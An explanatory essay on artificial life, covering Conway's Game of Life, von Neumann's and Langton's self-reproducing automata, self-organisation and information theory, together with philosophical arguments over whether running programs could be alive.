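# What artificial life and self-organising software can tell us about intelligence and autonomy

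## What artificial life studies

Artificial life is the study of life through man-made systems that show behaviour characteristic of living things. Most are computer programs, but some are robots or chemical droplets that move and change shape. The computer scientist Christopher Langton coined the field's name and organised its first meeting, *An Interdisciplinary Workshop on the Synthesis and Simulation of Living Systems*, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico from 21 to 25 September 1987. The 160 participants included biologists, physicists and programmers, and they brought models of flocking birds, growing plants, evolving programs and the origin of life.

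### The problem of a single example

All known organisms share a common ancestry on one planet and depend on carbon chemistry, and nearly all use the same genetic code. Langton's starting point was that biologists therefore cannot easily tell which shared features any living thing must have and which are early accidents that every later organism inherited. In *A New Definition of Artificial Life*, he repeats the remedy he had proposed for the 1987 workshop, which is to try to make organisms with a different chemistry, since they are unlikely to turn up soon. This would widen the subject of biology from "life-as-we-know-it" to "life-as-it-could-be".

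Artificial life research has two aims, which *From Text to Life* (2024) presents together. One is to understand existing life by imitating the processes behind it. The other is to build systems that count as living, whatever they are made of. The second aim depends on what Langton called the strong claim, that some artificial systems, possibly including running programs, would be alive and not only models of life.

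Critics asked early on how anyone would recognise success. Rocha argues in *The logical Mechanisms of Life* that if researchers pick out "life-like" behaviour because it reminds them of animals and plants, they tie life as it could be to life as we know it, and the search for universal principles becomes circular. The biologist John Maynard Smith called the field "a fact-free science". The complaint has less force against the first aim than against the second, because a modeller can compare a simulated flock with real starlings. Someone who announces a new form of life has no such comparison to make, and needs a theory of what separates the living from the non-living.

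Some early proponents of artificial life expected the arrival of artificial organisms to be the most significant event in history since human beings appeared. According to *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), researchers still study much the same questions, mostly on computers, but make more modest forecasts.

### Building from the bottom up

Langton proposed to work upwards from simple parts, whereas biologists have mostly worked downwards from the organism to its organs, cells and molecules. The builder starts with a large number of simple parts, gives each one a rule that depends only on what is near it, includes no central controller, and then runs the system to see what the parts do together. The model for this is the living cell, where many molecules, none of them alive, react with their neighbours and no molecule directs the rest.

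In *Artificial Life*, Bedau contrasts this bottom-up approach with traditional artificial intelligence, in which a complicated central program has access to the state of the entire system and can change any part of it. A programmer simulating a flock of birds from the top down would write a program that tracks every bird and assigns each a path. A programmer working from the bottom up would write a rule for one bird, give the same rule to a few hundred birds and see whether a flock forms. Often it does not, and the outcome is hard to predict from the rule alone.

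### The Game of Life

The standard setting for such experiments is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a few states. A rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and the states of nearby cells. All cells follow the same rule and update simultaneously.

The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"* (Gardner, 1970) introduced it to the public. It runs on an infinite square grid. Each cell is labelled live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A live cell stays live if it has two or three live neighbours and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three live neighbours and otherwise stays dead.

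A horizontal row of three live cells is small enough to work by hand. The starting pattern is on the left below, with # for a live cell. The middle shows how many live neighbours each cell has, and the right shows the result after one step.

```
. . . . .     1 2 3 2 1     . . # . .
. # # # .     1 1 2 1 1     . . # . .
. . . . .     1 2 3 2 1     . . # . .
```

The centre cell has two live neighbours and survives, while the two end cells have one each and die. The cells directly above and below the centre touch all three live cells, so both become live. No other dead cell has three live neighbours, so the row becomes a column. In the second step, for the same reasons, the centre survives, the top and bottom cells die, and the cells to the left and right of the centre become live, which restores the original row. Conway called this pattern the blinker, and it alternates between row and column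 for ever.

The glider is more surprising. It has five live cells:

```
. # .
. . #
# # #
```

After four steps the glider's shape reappears one cell further down and one cell to the right, and if nothing disturbs it, it continues across the board this way indefinitely. The cells themselves cannot move, and after eight steps the glider has no live cell in common with its starting position. The arrangement persists, much as a wave persists while the water under it changes, and this is a large part of why people interested in life found the game so suggestive.

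Conway chose the rule after long experiment, partly to make the fate of patterns hard to predict. Gardner reports that Conway conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit, and offered $50 for a proof or a disproof. Gardner noted that a "gun" that kept firing gliders would disprove the conjecture. Bedau's list of known structures now includes such guns, so the conjecture was false. It also includes logic circuits in which gliders carry the signals, and enough of these circuits can form a universal computer, a machine able to run any program. Philosophers call such large-scale behaviour weakly emergent because it follows from the small-scale rule, but people can derive it only by running the system.

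### Self-organisation

Self-organisation is the formation of large-scale order from local interactions, without a central controller or a plan of the result. Convection in a pan of oil is a physical example. When a cook warms a thin layer of oil gently and evenly from below, heat passes up through the still liquid. With stronger heating, warm oil rises in some places and cooler oil sinks in others, and the flow settles into a regular pattern of rolls or cells. This pattern arises from each bit of oil pushing on the next and is not present in the flame or the pan.

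A computational example is the "boids" program that Craig Reynolds published in 1987. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (Gershenson, Trianni and colleagues, 2019) summarises its three rules: each simulated bird stays close to its neighbours, matches their direction, and keeps far enough away to avoid collisions. The birds move in convincing flocks, although none of them leads and no line of the program describes a flock.

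The concept is looser than these examples suggest. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby coined the phrase "self-organizing system" in 1947. He later pointed out that most systems settle into some state or cycle, so anyone willing to call that end state "organised" can call almost any system self-organising. Gershenson (2024), in *Self-Organizing Systems*, accepts this and treats self-organisation as a way of describing a system, useful for studying how small-scale events produce a larger pattern. That seems right for flocks and convection. But because the label can be applied so widely, it is poor evidence by itself that a system resembles a living thing.

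### A machine that builds a copy of itself

Well before the field had a name, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could reproduce. There was reason to doubt it, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another apparently needs a full description of its product as well as the equipment to act on it. By this reasoning, each generation would be simpler than the last. Organisms are an exception, and over evolutionary time some have had descendants far more complicated than themselves.

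Von Neumann's answer, from lectures of 1948 and 1949, appears in his *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death. He imagined a machine floating on a lake among an unlimited supply of simple parts, including girders, switches, artificial muscles, and devices that weld and cut. A chain of girders serves as a tape that can store a coded description of any machine. The machine has three units. Unit A is a builder that assembles a machine X from loose parts, using up a description of X as it works. Unit B is a copier that, given a description, produces two. Unit C is a controller that runs the other two in a fixed order.

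1. C starts B, which turns one description of X into two.
2. C starts A, which builds X and uses up one of the descriptions.
3. C fastens the remaining description to X and cuts the pair loose.

If X is the machine A + B + C itself, the process ends with a new A + B + C that carries its own description and can repeat the process. If B makes three copies instead of two, the parent keeps a description as well. The construction is not circular, because von Neumann specified A, B and C to work for any X before he chose A + B + C as X.

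The design works because the machine uses the description in two ways. A interprets it as instructions, while B copies it without interpreting it. Because B does the copying, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways. They read genes to make proteins, and before dividing they copy the whole molecule, whatever it encodes. Von Neumann gave his lectures several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

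A growing crystal also makes more of itself, so a good definition of self-reproduction has to exclude such trivial cases. Von Neumann required that the machine be able to pass on mutations. Suppose X also contains a device D that has no part in reproduction. A random change in the description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile, but a change in the description of D produces a working offspring with a modified device, which its descendants inherit. Programmers later built on this possibility by letting self-copying programs evolve. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) also requires the self-copying machine to be a general-purpose computer. This excludes cases such as a grid where any cell switches on if a neighbour is on, in which a single cell "reproduces" trivially.

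Floating parts are hard to reason about exactly, so von Neumann moved the problem to a grid at the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, which is how cellular automata began. Each cell had 29 possible states and four neighbours, and the machine built its offspring by extending an arm of cells into a blank area and setting the states there one by one. Conway's game began as an attempt to simplify this system, according to the reference page *Conway's Game of Life*. The machine and its tape would have filled about 200,000 cells, far more than the computers of the 1950s could handle. Taylor and Dorin's *From Idea to Reality* dates the first working version, with some simplifications, to 1995.

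Von Neumann thus settled the logic of reproduction but left out much else. His machine needs no fuel, and Taylor and Dorin note that it cannot repair or maintain itself, so outside damage would easily stop it. It is also not a good example of self-organisation, and Gershenson and colleagues leave it off their list because a central controller builds the offspring step by step.

### Entropy and mutual information

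Many arguments about life and autonomy rely on two quantities from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all the values and the logarithm to base 2 gives an answer in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, since the toss can teach nobody anything. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten comes in between, at about 0.47 bits.

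Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair taken together. Toss two fair coins separately and the pair has 2 bits of entropy, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Now toss one coin and lay the second down to match it. The pair has only two possible outcomes and 1 bit of entropy, and the mutual information is 1 bit: a look at either coin reveals the other. If the person laying down the second coin makes a random mistake one time in ten, the mutual information drops to about 0.53 bits. The measure is symmetrical, so it cannot show which coin was the original.

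Since entropy is low when a system is predictable, some researchers use a fall in entropy as a measure of self-organisation. Gershenson warns that the result depends on how the observer groups the system's states. Suppose a particle sits in one of four boxes arranged in a square. At first it is equally likely to be in either of the two left-hand boxes, and later in either of the two upper ones. An observer who records only "upper or lower" correctly finds that entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0, while one who records only "left or right" finds, also correctly, that it has risen from 0 to 1 bit.

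### Alive, autonomous, intelligent

People who argue about artificial life often treat three questions as one: whether a system is alive, whether it is autonomous, and whether it is intelligent.

Dictionaries define life by functions such as metabolism, growth, reproduction and response to the environment. Langton writes that an artefact showing all of these would not necessarily be alive, just as a black object is not necessarily a raven. He proposes calling things that show these functions to some degree "animate", and keeps "alive" for something further. Something can also be alive without showing every function on the list, as with a mule, which cannot reproduce.

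A system is autonomous to the extent that it determines its own states, persistence and aims. It can determine some of these and not others. Von Neumann's automaton runs without an operator and makes its own successors, but a designer wrote its description, its parts are supplied, and it does nothing to keep itself in working order. Langton thinks that whether something is alive depends on whether it has its own aims. In his view, an artefact gets its purpose from its maker, an organism has its own, and machines that reproduced and evolved might in time acquire theirs. Someone could reject this link between autonomy and life while agreeing with everything else he says about reproduction.

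Intelligence, in the ordinary sense, is how well a system solves problems. A chess program can beat every human player, but few people would call it alive or expect it to do anything to keep itself running. A bacterium feeds, repairs itself and divides, though it can't play chess. Bedau holds that surviving in a changing and uncertain environment seems to take at least rudimentary intelligence. If so, anything that lives in such an environment is at least a little intelligent, but it does not follow that anything intelligent is alive.

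## Langton's claim that life is organisation, not material

The strong claim about artificial life is that some programs might be living things, which goes beyond the uncontroversial claim that programs can imitate them. Langton was pursuing this idea before the Los Alamos workshop. In *Studying Artificial Life with Cellular Automata*, Langton (1986) set the field the ultimate goal of building models so lifelike that they "cease to be models of life and become examples of life themselves". Ideally, this would happen in a virtual medium, where the essence of life no longer depended on the details of any particular hardware.

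Across several papers, the argument for this runs roughly as follows.

1. The parts of an organism are lifeless, so whether it is alive depends on how they are organised.
2. The same organisation could occur in other materials.
3. A running program can have that organisation, and not merely describe it.

If all three premises hold, some running programs would be alive. The critics mostly accept that the parts of living things are lifeless and that life might be made of other materials, but they dispute the step from other materials to running programs.

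### Lifeless parts

Langton starts from a biochemistry textbook by Albert Lehninger, who asks why living matter differs so much from non-living matter when both consist of inanimate molecules. Vitalists had answered that organisms contain a special life force. Lehninger answers that the molecules in an organism obey the same chemical laws as any others but also have a special set of relationships with one another, which he calls the "molecular logic of the living state". Langton takes this phrase literally and reasons that if life has a logic, something other than molecules might carry it out.

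Even critics of the strong claim accept that the parts of living things are lifeless. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1993), in *Artificial Life: Synthetic Versus Virtual*, suggests that people believed in a vital force only because they pictured living things as having minds, and that life without the mind is no more special than biochemistry. The philosopher Eric Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, holds that living things differ from non-living ones in how their parts interact, not in what they are made of.

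Still, the lifelessness of the parts does not show that life depends on organisation alone. No single carbon atom is hard, and carbon atoms form diamond in one arrangement and soft graphite in another, so hardness depends on organisation. But it also depends on the atoms, because silicon atoms arranged like the carbon in diamond form a much softer crystal. Life could likewise depend on both organisation and material.

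### The same organisation in other materials

Langton gets round this problem by describing the organisation in terms of what its parts do. Proteins and nucleic acids speed up particular reactions, carry substances about, provide structural material, regulate one another, protect against invaders, and store and copy information. Langton would accept anything that filled a similar set of roles, whether or not it looked like a protein. His candidates are moving patterns in a cellular automaton, similar to gliders, which can run into one another and change what they hit.

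Langton wanted a system that shared one feature of living cells, where the molecules that do the work are also what gets worked on. Enzymes help to build, alter and break down other enzymes, and a single cell may have hundreds of thousands of such molecules active at once. Most programmers make sure their programs never modify themselves or each other, but in a cellular automaton a moving pattern can both act on other patterns and be acted on by them. Some automata can also support patterns that perform any computable task. Langton concluded that artificial life on a grid was "a distinct possibility", a more cautious verdict than some of his later ones.

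In the essay *Artificial Life*, Langton also argues from the history of computing. He recalls that Church, Turing and other logicians worked out in the early twentieth century what a mechanical procedure is. They found that they could specify a machine completely without mentioning its material, so "machineness" belonged to its logical form. Langton expects the same to be true of "aliveness", and in a passage that Rocha quotes, he calls this the principal assumption of the field.

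The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the logicians were defining machines that compute. Two adding machines do the same job if they return the same sums, whether they are made of brass or silicon. A pump can also be made of different materials, such as brass or plastic, and an engineer can write down its design as a set of formal rules, but it has to move fluid to count as a pump.

In *Learning from Functionalism* (1992), the philosopher Elliott Sober compared the strong claim with the same debate about minds, and made what is probably the most useful single correction to Langton's argument. He argued that a property can occur in many materials without being computational. The two ideas are easy to confuse because computation is the best-known example of something that doesn't depend on its material. Someone could be sure that life exists somewhere in a chemistry without carbon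 and still have no reason to think it could exist as a program.

Harnad uses the example of eyes in a related argument. The human retina and the eye of the horseshoe crab turn light into signals with different equipment, and there are surely other ways to do it that evolution never tried. So seeing, or at least its first stage, can occur in many materials, but every device that does it has to take in light. A program that manipulates symbols about light, with no sensor attached, does not carry out even this first stage.

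The same gap exists in the philosophy of mind. Functionalists hold that mental states are wholly functional states, and most of them also believe that a digital computer could be conscious if it ran the right program. In *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, Schwitzgebel points out that this belief follows from functionalism only if a digital program can perform the functions in question.

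Other writers doubt that organisation can be separated so cleanly from material. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen thought that the two might not be separable in living things. Thagard, in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, argues that real information processing needs energy, and that energy depends on the material. Thagard is writing about thinking, but the point applies at least as well to organisms, which have to obtain energy to stay alive. An arrangement that keeps itself supplied with energy in one material might fail to do so in another. The second premise therefore remains plausible if it means only that some other chemistry could support life, but it is much less secure if it means that any material will do as long as the logic is right.

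### A loop that copies itself

The third premise is easier to judge with an actual example, and Langton had built a good one. In *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, Langton (1984) looked for the simplest pattern that truly copies itself. Earlier theorists had excluded trivial cases by requiring a general-purpose machine like von Neumann's, which could build whatever it had a description of. Langton thought this too strict because nobody has shown that any organism can do this, and the first self-copying molecules almost certainly couldn't.

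Langton instead required that the parent play the main role in directing the construction, and that it use its stored information both as instructions and as data to copy. These requirements still exclude the trivial case of a single live cell that multiplies, because there the grid's rule does all the copying.

Langton's loop lives on a grid with eight states, numbered 0 to 7, where each cell responds to its own state and those of its four nearest neighbours. The loop fits into a rectangle of 10 by 15 cells. Von Neumann's machine was far larger, and even a simplified version by the computer scientist Edgar Codd, which also used eight states, took up tens of thousands of cells. This is the loop at the start, with dots for background cells in state 0:

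```
.22222222......
2170140142.....
2022222202.....
272....212.....
212....212.....
202....212.....
272....212.....
21222222122222.
207107107111112
.2222222222222.
```

The 2s form a sheath around a channel of 1s, and signals travel along the channel. Each signal is a pair of cells, with a 7 or a 4 in front and a 0 behind. Six 7-signals and two 4-signals circulate anticlockwise. The loop builds its offspring at the arm on the bottom right.

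The difficulty was to fit the instructions for building a loop into a loop of the same size. In Codd's machine, the instruction to lengthen a channel by one cell took up six cells, so a loop could never hold enough of them. Langton got round this in two ways. He made the loop square, so that it needs instructions for only one side and one corner, which it then carries out four times. He also changed the rule of the grid so that shorter signals would do more. The copying goes like this:

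1. When a signal reaches the junction between the loop and the arm, it splits into two copies. One continues round the loop and the other travels down the arm.
2. At the tip of the arm, each 7-signal lengthens the arm by one cell, and two 4-signals in a row turn it to the left. One circuit of the signals produces a side and a corner.
3. After four sides the arm runs into itself and fuses, which closes the new loop. Signals that collide at the join produce two new signals. One of them dissolves the connection between parent and offspring, and the other starts an arm on the offspring.
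4. At step 151 the offspring is an exact copy of the original loop, and the parent is preparing to build another one above itself.

The junction copies the information without interpreting it, and the tip interprets it as an instruction. Von Neumann's description was stored on a passive tape, but the loop's description moves, and the body does little more than carry it.

Whether the parent directs the copying is a matter of degree. Langton made the loop small partly by moving work from the loop into the rule, so someone could object that the rule does too much. He answers that the parent must have most of the responsibility but not all of it, since self-copying molecules also depend on chemistry they did not create. That seems fair, because the loop's sequence of signals determines what the arm builds and in what order, whereas the single live cell in the trivial example determines neither.

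As loops multiply, they run out of room. The first loop has room for four offspring, but each of these has room for only two. When the next site is occupied, a loop retracts its arm and blocks its own channel. The rule then erases its signals one by one, leaving an empty loop that Langton calls "dead". After several generations, the colony has a reproducing edge around a growing core of dead loops, like a coral reef.

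The loop shows some of the dictionary's signs of life. It reproduces, its offspring grow from a bent arm to full size, and it responds to its surroundings, though only to whether a neighbouring site is free. It has no metabolism, because its cells simply change according to the rule and it takes in nothing that it could run short of. It can't adapt either, because every copy is exact and natural selection has no differences to act on. It also has little room for anything like the spare device in von Neumann's design, which could mutate safely. Its channel is 28 cells long, and the eight signals, all of which are used for copying, take up 24 of those cells at Langton's three-cell spacing.

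Langton conceded two years later that a self-reproducing machine might not count as alive by itself. He thought a small colony of different machines would be much more like a living cell if they shared the copying equipment and each did a job that helped the colony reproduce. Such colonies could evolve if there were some variation in the descriptions. He saw no reason in principle why patterns on a grid could not form such a colony, but he had no working example.

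### Can a definition settle it?

In his introduction to the proceedings of the second artificial life conference, quoted by Olson, Langton also argued that any list of criteria broad enough to cover all known life will cover some computer processes too, so anyone who accepts the list must accept that those processes are alive. This argument would avoid having to check examples one at a time.

This is false as a statement about *any* list. Rocha describes known life as organisations that reproduce and evolve through the biochemistry of DNA, RNA and protein. That criterion covers all known organisms and excludes every program. Langton would presumably object that this biochemistry is an accident of life on Earth, not part of life's essence. He may be right, but he would be assuming that life could occur in other materials, and in computers in particular, which is what the argument was supposed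 to support.

Lists of functions don't help much more. If metabolism is on the list, a biologist and a programmer can agree that all living things metabolise and still disagree about whether a program does or only contains numbers that stand for food. Langton's own later comparison with ravens also counts against him here. Lange takes up the same difficulty in *Life, "Artificial Life," and Scientific Explanation*, where he asks how life is related to the "signs of life". The argument from definitions works only if having the signs is enough to be alive.

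### Simulation and realisation

Langton's main defence of the third premise is that a process can be genuine even if its parts are artificial. He admits that Reynolds's boids have no bodies and are nothing like birds, but he holds that flocking boids and flocking birds are two instances of the same phenomenon, flocking. In another passage that Rocha quotes, Langton writes that if the components are right, the processes are "every bit as genuine as the natural processes they imitate".

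The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee disagreed in the same volume of proceedings. He distinguished simulations, which represent something else in symbols, from realisations, which are material things that carry out a function. The accuracy of a simulation need not have any bearing on how well a realisation works. A paper plane flies even though it is useless for predicting how an airliner behaves, which a flight simulator can reproduce in great detail without leaving the ground. If Pattee is right, Langton's hope that models might become so lifelike that they cease to be models is confused, because adding detail to a simulation only produces a more detailed simulation.

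Pattee left open the possibility of life in a computer. Rocha reports that he proposed that artificial organisms could count as realisations if they could make measurements, meaning that they could sort their surroundings, natural or artificial, into categories. This condition draws on Pattee's wider work on how symbols come to control matter. He also insisted that judging a realisation requires a theory of the system, because mimicry alone is a poor guide. Sober makes a similar distinction by pointing out that a computer isn't a bridge, even when an engineer uses it to calculate what will happen to a bridge under stress.

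Harnad goes further than Pattee and rules out purely computational life. He says virtual living systems are no more alive than "a virtual furnace is hot". Thompson (1997), in *Symbol Grounding*, describes symbols as physical items that people can identify by their form and interpret as having a meaning. Harnad argues that a computer changes symbols according to their form alone, and that their meaning comes from whoever interprets them. A simulation of the solar system could match the planets perfectly, giving the position of each one far into the future, yet nothing in the computer would have a planet's mass or travel round a star. Harnad calls such a program a "symbolic oracle", because people can consult it to predict and explain the real thing.

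In a conversation with Harnad, Langton posed a harder case, in which a programmer encoded the conditions on Earth when life began and the right evolutionary mechanisms. The program might evolve the first cells, then animals, and eventually Langton and Harnad having that same conversation. Langton asked how Harnad could doubt that the virtual life was real if every property of the real biosphere had a counterpart in the virtual one.

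Harnad accepts every detail of the story but argues that the virtual organisms would not be alive. However closely a simulated organism matches a real one, it has the matching properties only under an interpretation of its symbols, while a real organism has its properties whether or not anybody interprets it. Harnad compares the program to a book full of sentences about the universe, and thinks people more readily mistake the program for what it describes because its symbols change.

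The book comparison leaves out that a computer running Langton's loop goes through a long series of physical states, each of which causes the next, while a book on a shelf does nothing. Some simulations are also real instances of what they simulate. A virtual fire isn't hot, but a simulated game of chess is a game of chess, and a simulated addition gives the correct sum. Whether a simulation could be alive therefore depends largely on whether being alive is more like being hot or more like playing chess.

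Judging by the loop, the answer differs from one sign of life to another. When the loop copies itself, the computer's memory ends up with two instances of a pattern where it had one, and the earlier instance caused the later one. This is true whatever anyone takes the pattern to mean, so Harnad's objection doesn't apply to copying. A programmer could simulate feeding by giving each loop a number labelled "energy" that falls whenever the loop builds something, but only the label would make it energy. The actual electricity comes from the power supply, and the loop plays no part in obtaining it. The third premise therefore has a good chance of being true if life needs only copying and what can follow from it, but Harnad is right about programs like this one if life needs metabolism.

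Harnad allows that there could be "synthetic" life made of radically different materials and working on different principles, provided that it interacts with the real world as organisms do. He could therefore accept a robot or a chemical droplet as alive, but not even the best possible simulation. He later added that it is unclear how closely synthetic life would have to resemble natural life, and whether it would have to match organisms molecule for molecule.

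### What would be alive?

Olson thinks this debate has skipped an earlier question. There is no life without living things, so anyone who claims there is life in a computer should be able to say which thing is alive. Pointing to a shape on the monitor doesn't settle it. If the organism is inside the machine, they need to say which part of the machine it is. If it isn't, they need to say where it is and what stops it from physically interacting with people. Olson considers the four answers he can think of.

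Olson has most often heard that the organism is an abstract pattern of information, something like a program. A program in this sense is what a company owns when it holds the copyright, not any particular copy, and it has no weight, shape or location. But organisms grow, metabolise and die, which an abstract pattern can't do. When someone corrupts a program, only one copy changes. For Olson, calling the program itself alive is like saying that the species *Elephas maximus* is a living thing and the individual elephants in India are not.

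He then adds an argument for anyone who still thinks that patterns can be alive. An elephant is at least as lifelike as any computer, and it too embodies many patterns. If the right pattern in a computer is a living thing, the corresponding pattern in an elephant must be one as well, so there would be a purely informational elephant in addition to the one made of flesh. The elephant that eats 300 pounds of plants a day can't be the pattern, because it weighs five tons and no pattern does. So in nature, every living pattern belongs to a living body. By the same reasoning, an informational organism in a computer should come with a physical organism in the computer, and Langton's supporters have to say what that is.

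Supporters of Langton's claim might say that a living thing in a computer is an electronic process in the circuits. Olson accepts that programs can produce physical processes, and that some may one day be as complex as the simplest organism. But an elephant's metabolism is also a physical process. It happens to the elephant's atoms, and it doesn't have tusks or floppy ears as parts. If processes can be alive, there are two living things where people thought there was one, the elephant and its metabolism. And since an elephant's metabolism can't exist without an elephant, a living process in a computer should also come with a living piece of hardware.

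Both of Olson's elephant arguments rely on counting. His opponents can't easily reply that it does no harm to call the metabolism alive in a secondary sense, because they want their creations to be alive in the same sense as elephants. People use such a secondary sense when they call a party lively without counting it as a guest.

That leaves hardware, which Olson finds the most defensible option. In a bacterium, chemical metabolism joins lifeless atoms into one living thing. Perhaps a sufficiently complex electronic circuit could do the same for some of the metal and silicon in a computer. The organism would be a spidery object with a definite size and mass. It would be more like a plant than an animal, since it could move only by taking in or giving up bits of the machine. When the program stopped, it would die and leave a "wiry corpse". If such organisms existed, biologists would have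 to recognise a division between chemical and electronic life deeper than any they know now. Olson calls the hypothesis bold but "not obviously absurd".

The philosopher Brian Keeley had already defended a similar view, in a passage that Olson quotes. Keeley argued that blip world, a program modelled on Thomas Ray's self-copying programs, shows biological behaviour because of its physical properties rather than its computational ones, since the computer running it is "a very down-to-earth physical system". This is a good answer to the objection that virtual organisms are only symbols that need an interpreter, because a circuit behaves the same way whether or not anyone interprets it.

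But treating an organism as a piece of hardware is awkward for Langton, who wanted to free life from its hardware. It implies that the same program running on two different computers produces two bodies with different anatomies, and which of them are alive may depend on how each machine is wired. Langton doesn't seem to have settled on a view. In one essay, he denies that life is a computation and says that if we bring life to computers, it will be because computers can be organised so that they become alive. Later in the same essay, he writes that computers themselves will not be alive but will support "informational universes" with their own populations of informational molecules. Olson's complaint that nobody has said what the organisms are seems justified.

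Circuits also differ from metabolism in a way that Olson does not press. Metabolism makes the molecules that carry it out and replaces them as they break down, whereas a running program only changes the electrical state of components that were there before it started and will be there after it stops. If metabolism unites atoms into an organism because it keeps producing that organism's material, present-day circuits do not unite atoms in the same way, however complicated they are.

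Olson's remaining candidate is an inhabitant of another world. Pattee had asked why people who accept life in strange chemical environments should insist that the environment can't be symbolic. The physicist Steen Rasmussen went further, arguing that an artificial organism must perceive a reality, R2, that is as real to it as our reality, R1, is to us. The interactions in R2 need not directly obey our physics, so a programmer can create "a more general physics" than the one we know. On this view, the monitor shows pictures of events in that other world.

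In reply, Olson compares programmers with novelists. If writing a program brings a world into existence, it is hard to see why writing *The Hobbit* didn't create a planet with elves and goblins on it. Programs are far more specific than novels. Conan Doyle's stories don't settle what Sherlock Holmes would do in a case Doyle never wrote about, whereas a program, at least ideally, gives a definite result for any starting conditions. But adding detail to a description doesn't make it more likely to be true of anything, and if anything makes it less likely. Olson concludes that someone who believes in hobbits on these grounds may believe in virtual organisms too, but should then admit that any storyteller can create life. The programs are valuable for what they help people learn about living systems.

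A running program also differs from a novel in that it causes things to happen in the machine. This helps Rasmussen less than it might seem to, because the effects are physical events in the computer, and anyone who relies on them is back to looking for the organism in the hardware or its processes. Rasmussen's talk of what the organism perceives also assumes that there is an organism, which is the point in dispute.

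### Two senses of "make"

About ten years after the workshop, Langton turned from the material of an artificial organism to its origin. *A New Definition of Artificial Life* traced the difference between an organism's purpose and an artefact's to two senses of "make". A watchmaker makes a watch by assembling separate parts into something of a different kind, and gives the watch its purpose. A bacterium makes more bacteria by growing and dividing, and their purpose is their own. The distinction depends on how a thing came about and not on whether its maker was human, since termites assemble their mounds in the same sense that people assemble watches.

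Langton believed that people could assemble something that then makes more of itself, since von Neumann had proved that machines can reproduce. Darwin had explained how purposes could arise in nature without any earlier purpose behind them, and programmers can build natural selection into their machines. The first generation would be artificial, but its descendants might develop purposes through their own evolution, and Langton was willing to call them a new form of "natural" life. He remarked that the religious account of creation already has this structure, since God assembles the first organisms and they then reproduce.

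Langton's own loop shows that reproduction alone doesn't create new purposes. He assembled the first loop and every later one came from a parent, but the copies are exact, so nothing in the hundredth generation serves a purpose that the first loop didn't. New purposes can arise only if programs inherit differences that affect how well they copy themselves, as in Ray's evolving system Tierra. An instruction may then be present because it helped the program's ancestors reproduce, although no programmer put it there for that reason. It seems reasonable to say that the instruction has a purpose, in the modest sense in which the heart is for pumping blood. Langton wanted something more, an inner purpose that coordinates everything an organism does, and he admitted that he didn't know how this arises physically.

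The revision also fits badly with the claim that life is organisation. Suppose a programmer copies an evolved program by hand, instruction by instruction. The two programs have the same organisation. But by Langton's account of making, the evolved program has its own purpose and the copy has only the programmer's. If that difference decides which of them is alive, life depends on ancestry as well as organisation. If it doesn't, evolution is just one way of arriving at the right organisation, and the two senses of "make" matter less than Langton suggests. He may well have meant only this, since he writes of machines that gain "purposeful mechanisms" by evolving, and a mechanism is part of how a thing is organised.

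By the end of the essay, Langton questions the distinction himself. Termites assemble their mound, but a colony and its mound together produce more colonies with mounds, so the whole reproduces. Langton says the same about people and their cities. He infers that human technology is part of nature, and hopes that "artificial life" will one day mean the same as "biology". But belonging to a larger whole that reproduces does not make a thing alive. The termite mound is not alive, and a program that people write, copy and keep running is in much the same position.

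## Which kind of information could define life

Langton wanted to describe living things by their organisation alone. Many researchers who share that aim describe the organisation as information, but they mean different things by the word. It can refer to the sequence of a gene, a bird's memory of where it hid its food, or the number of steps it takes to build a molecule. Someone could consider one of these essential to life and the others irrelevant.

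Five cases help to distinguish the senses of information. A crystal grows by repeating its own pattern. A flame keeps itself going by drawing in fuel and air. A virus has genes but can't copy them outside a host cell. A mule is plainly alive but can't breed. A computer disk can hold a bacterium's whole genome sequence without doing anything bacteria do. A sense of information that defines life should include the mule and exclude the crystal, the flame and the disk. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, so a definition could reasonably include or exclude them.

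### How far a genome reflects its surroundings

In *Information Theory in Molecular Biology*, the physicist Christoph Adami reserves the word "information" for the part of a genetic sequence that is about the organism's environment. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* likewise compares an organism's DNA to a "book" about its environment. Adami explains that measuring a genome's entropy isn't enough to identify this information. DNA has four letters, so its entropy can be at most 2 bits per letter, and real DNA comes close to that, as a random string would.

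Nobody can pick out this part from a single sequence, because letters that matter look just like letters that don't. Adami therefore compares many working versions of the same sequence across a population. Where a letter matters, most mutations do harm, selection removes them, and nearly every individual ends up with the same letter. Where it doesn't matter, mutations accumulate until all four letters are equally common. For a sequence of L letters, the information in bits is

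I = 2L − H, where H = −Σⱼ Σᵢ pⱼ(i) log₂ pⱼ(i),

and pⱼ(i) is the share of the population with letter i at position j. The 2L is the entropy the sequence would have if every letter were equally likely everywhere, and H is the entropy that remains once the environment has done its work. Here is a toy population of four organisms with four letters each:

```
position      1    2    3    4
organism 1    G    A    A    A
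organism 2    G    A    C    C
organism 3    G    G    G    A
organism 4    G    G    T    T
entropy       0    1    2    1.5
```

The entropies add up to 4.5 bits, so the information is 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 bits. Position 1 contributes its full 2 bits and position 3 contributes none. A real estimate needs far more than four organisms, and the formula does not account for correlations between positions.

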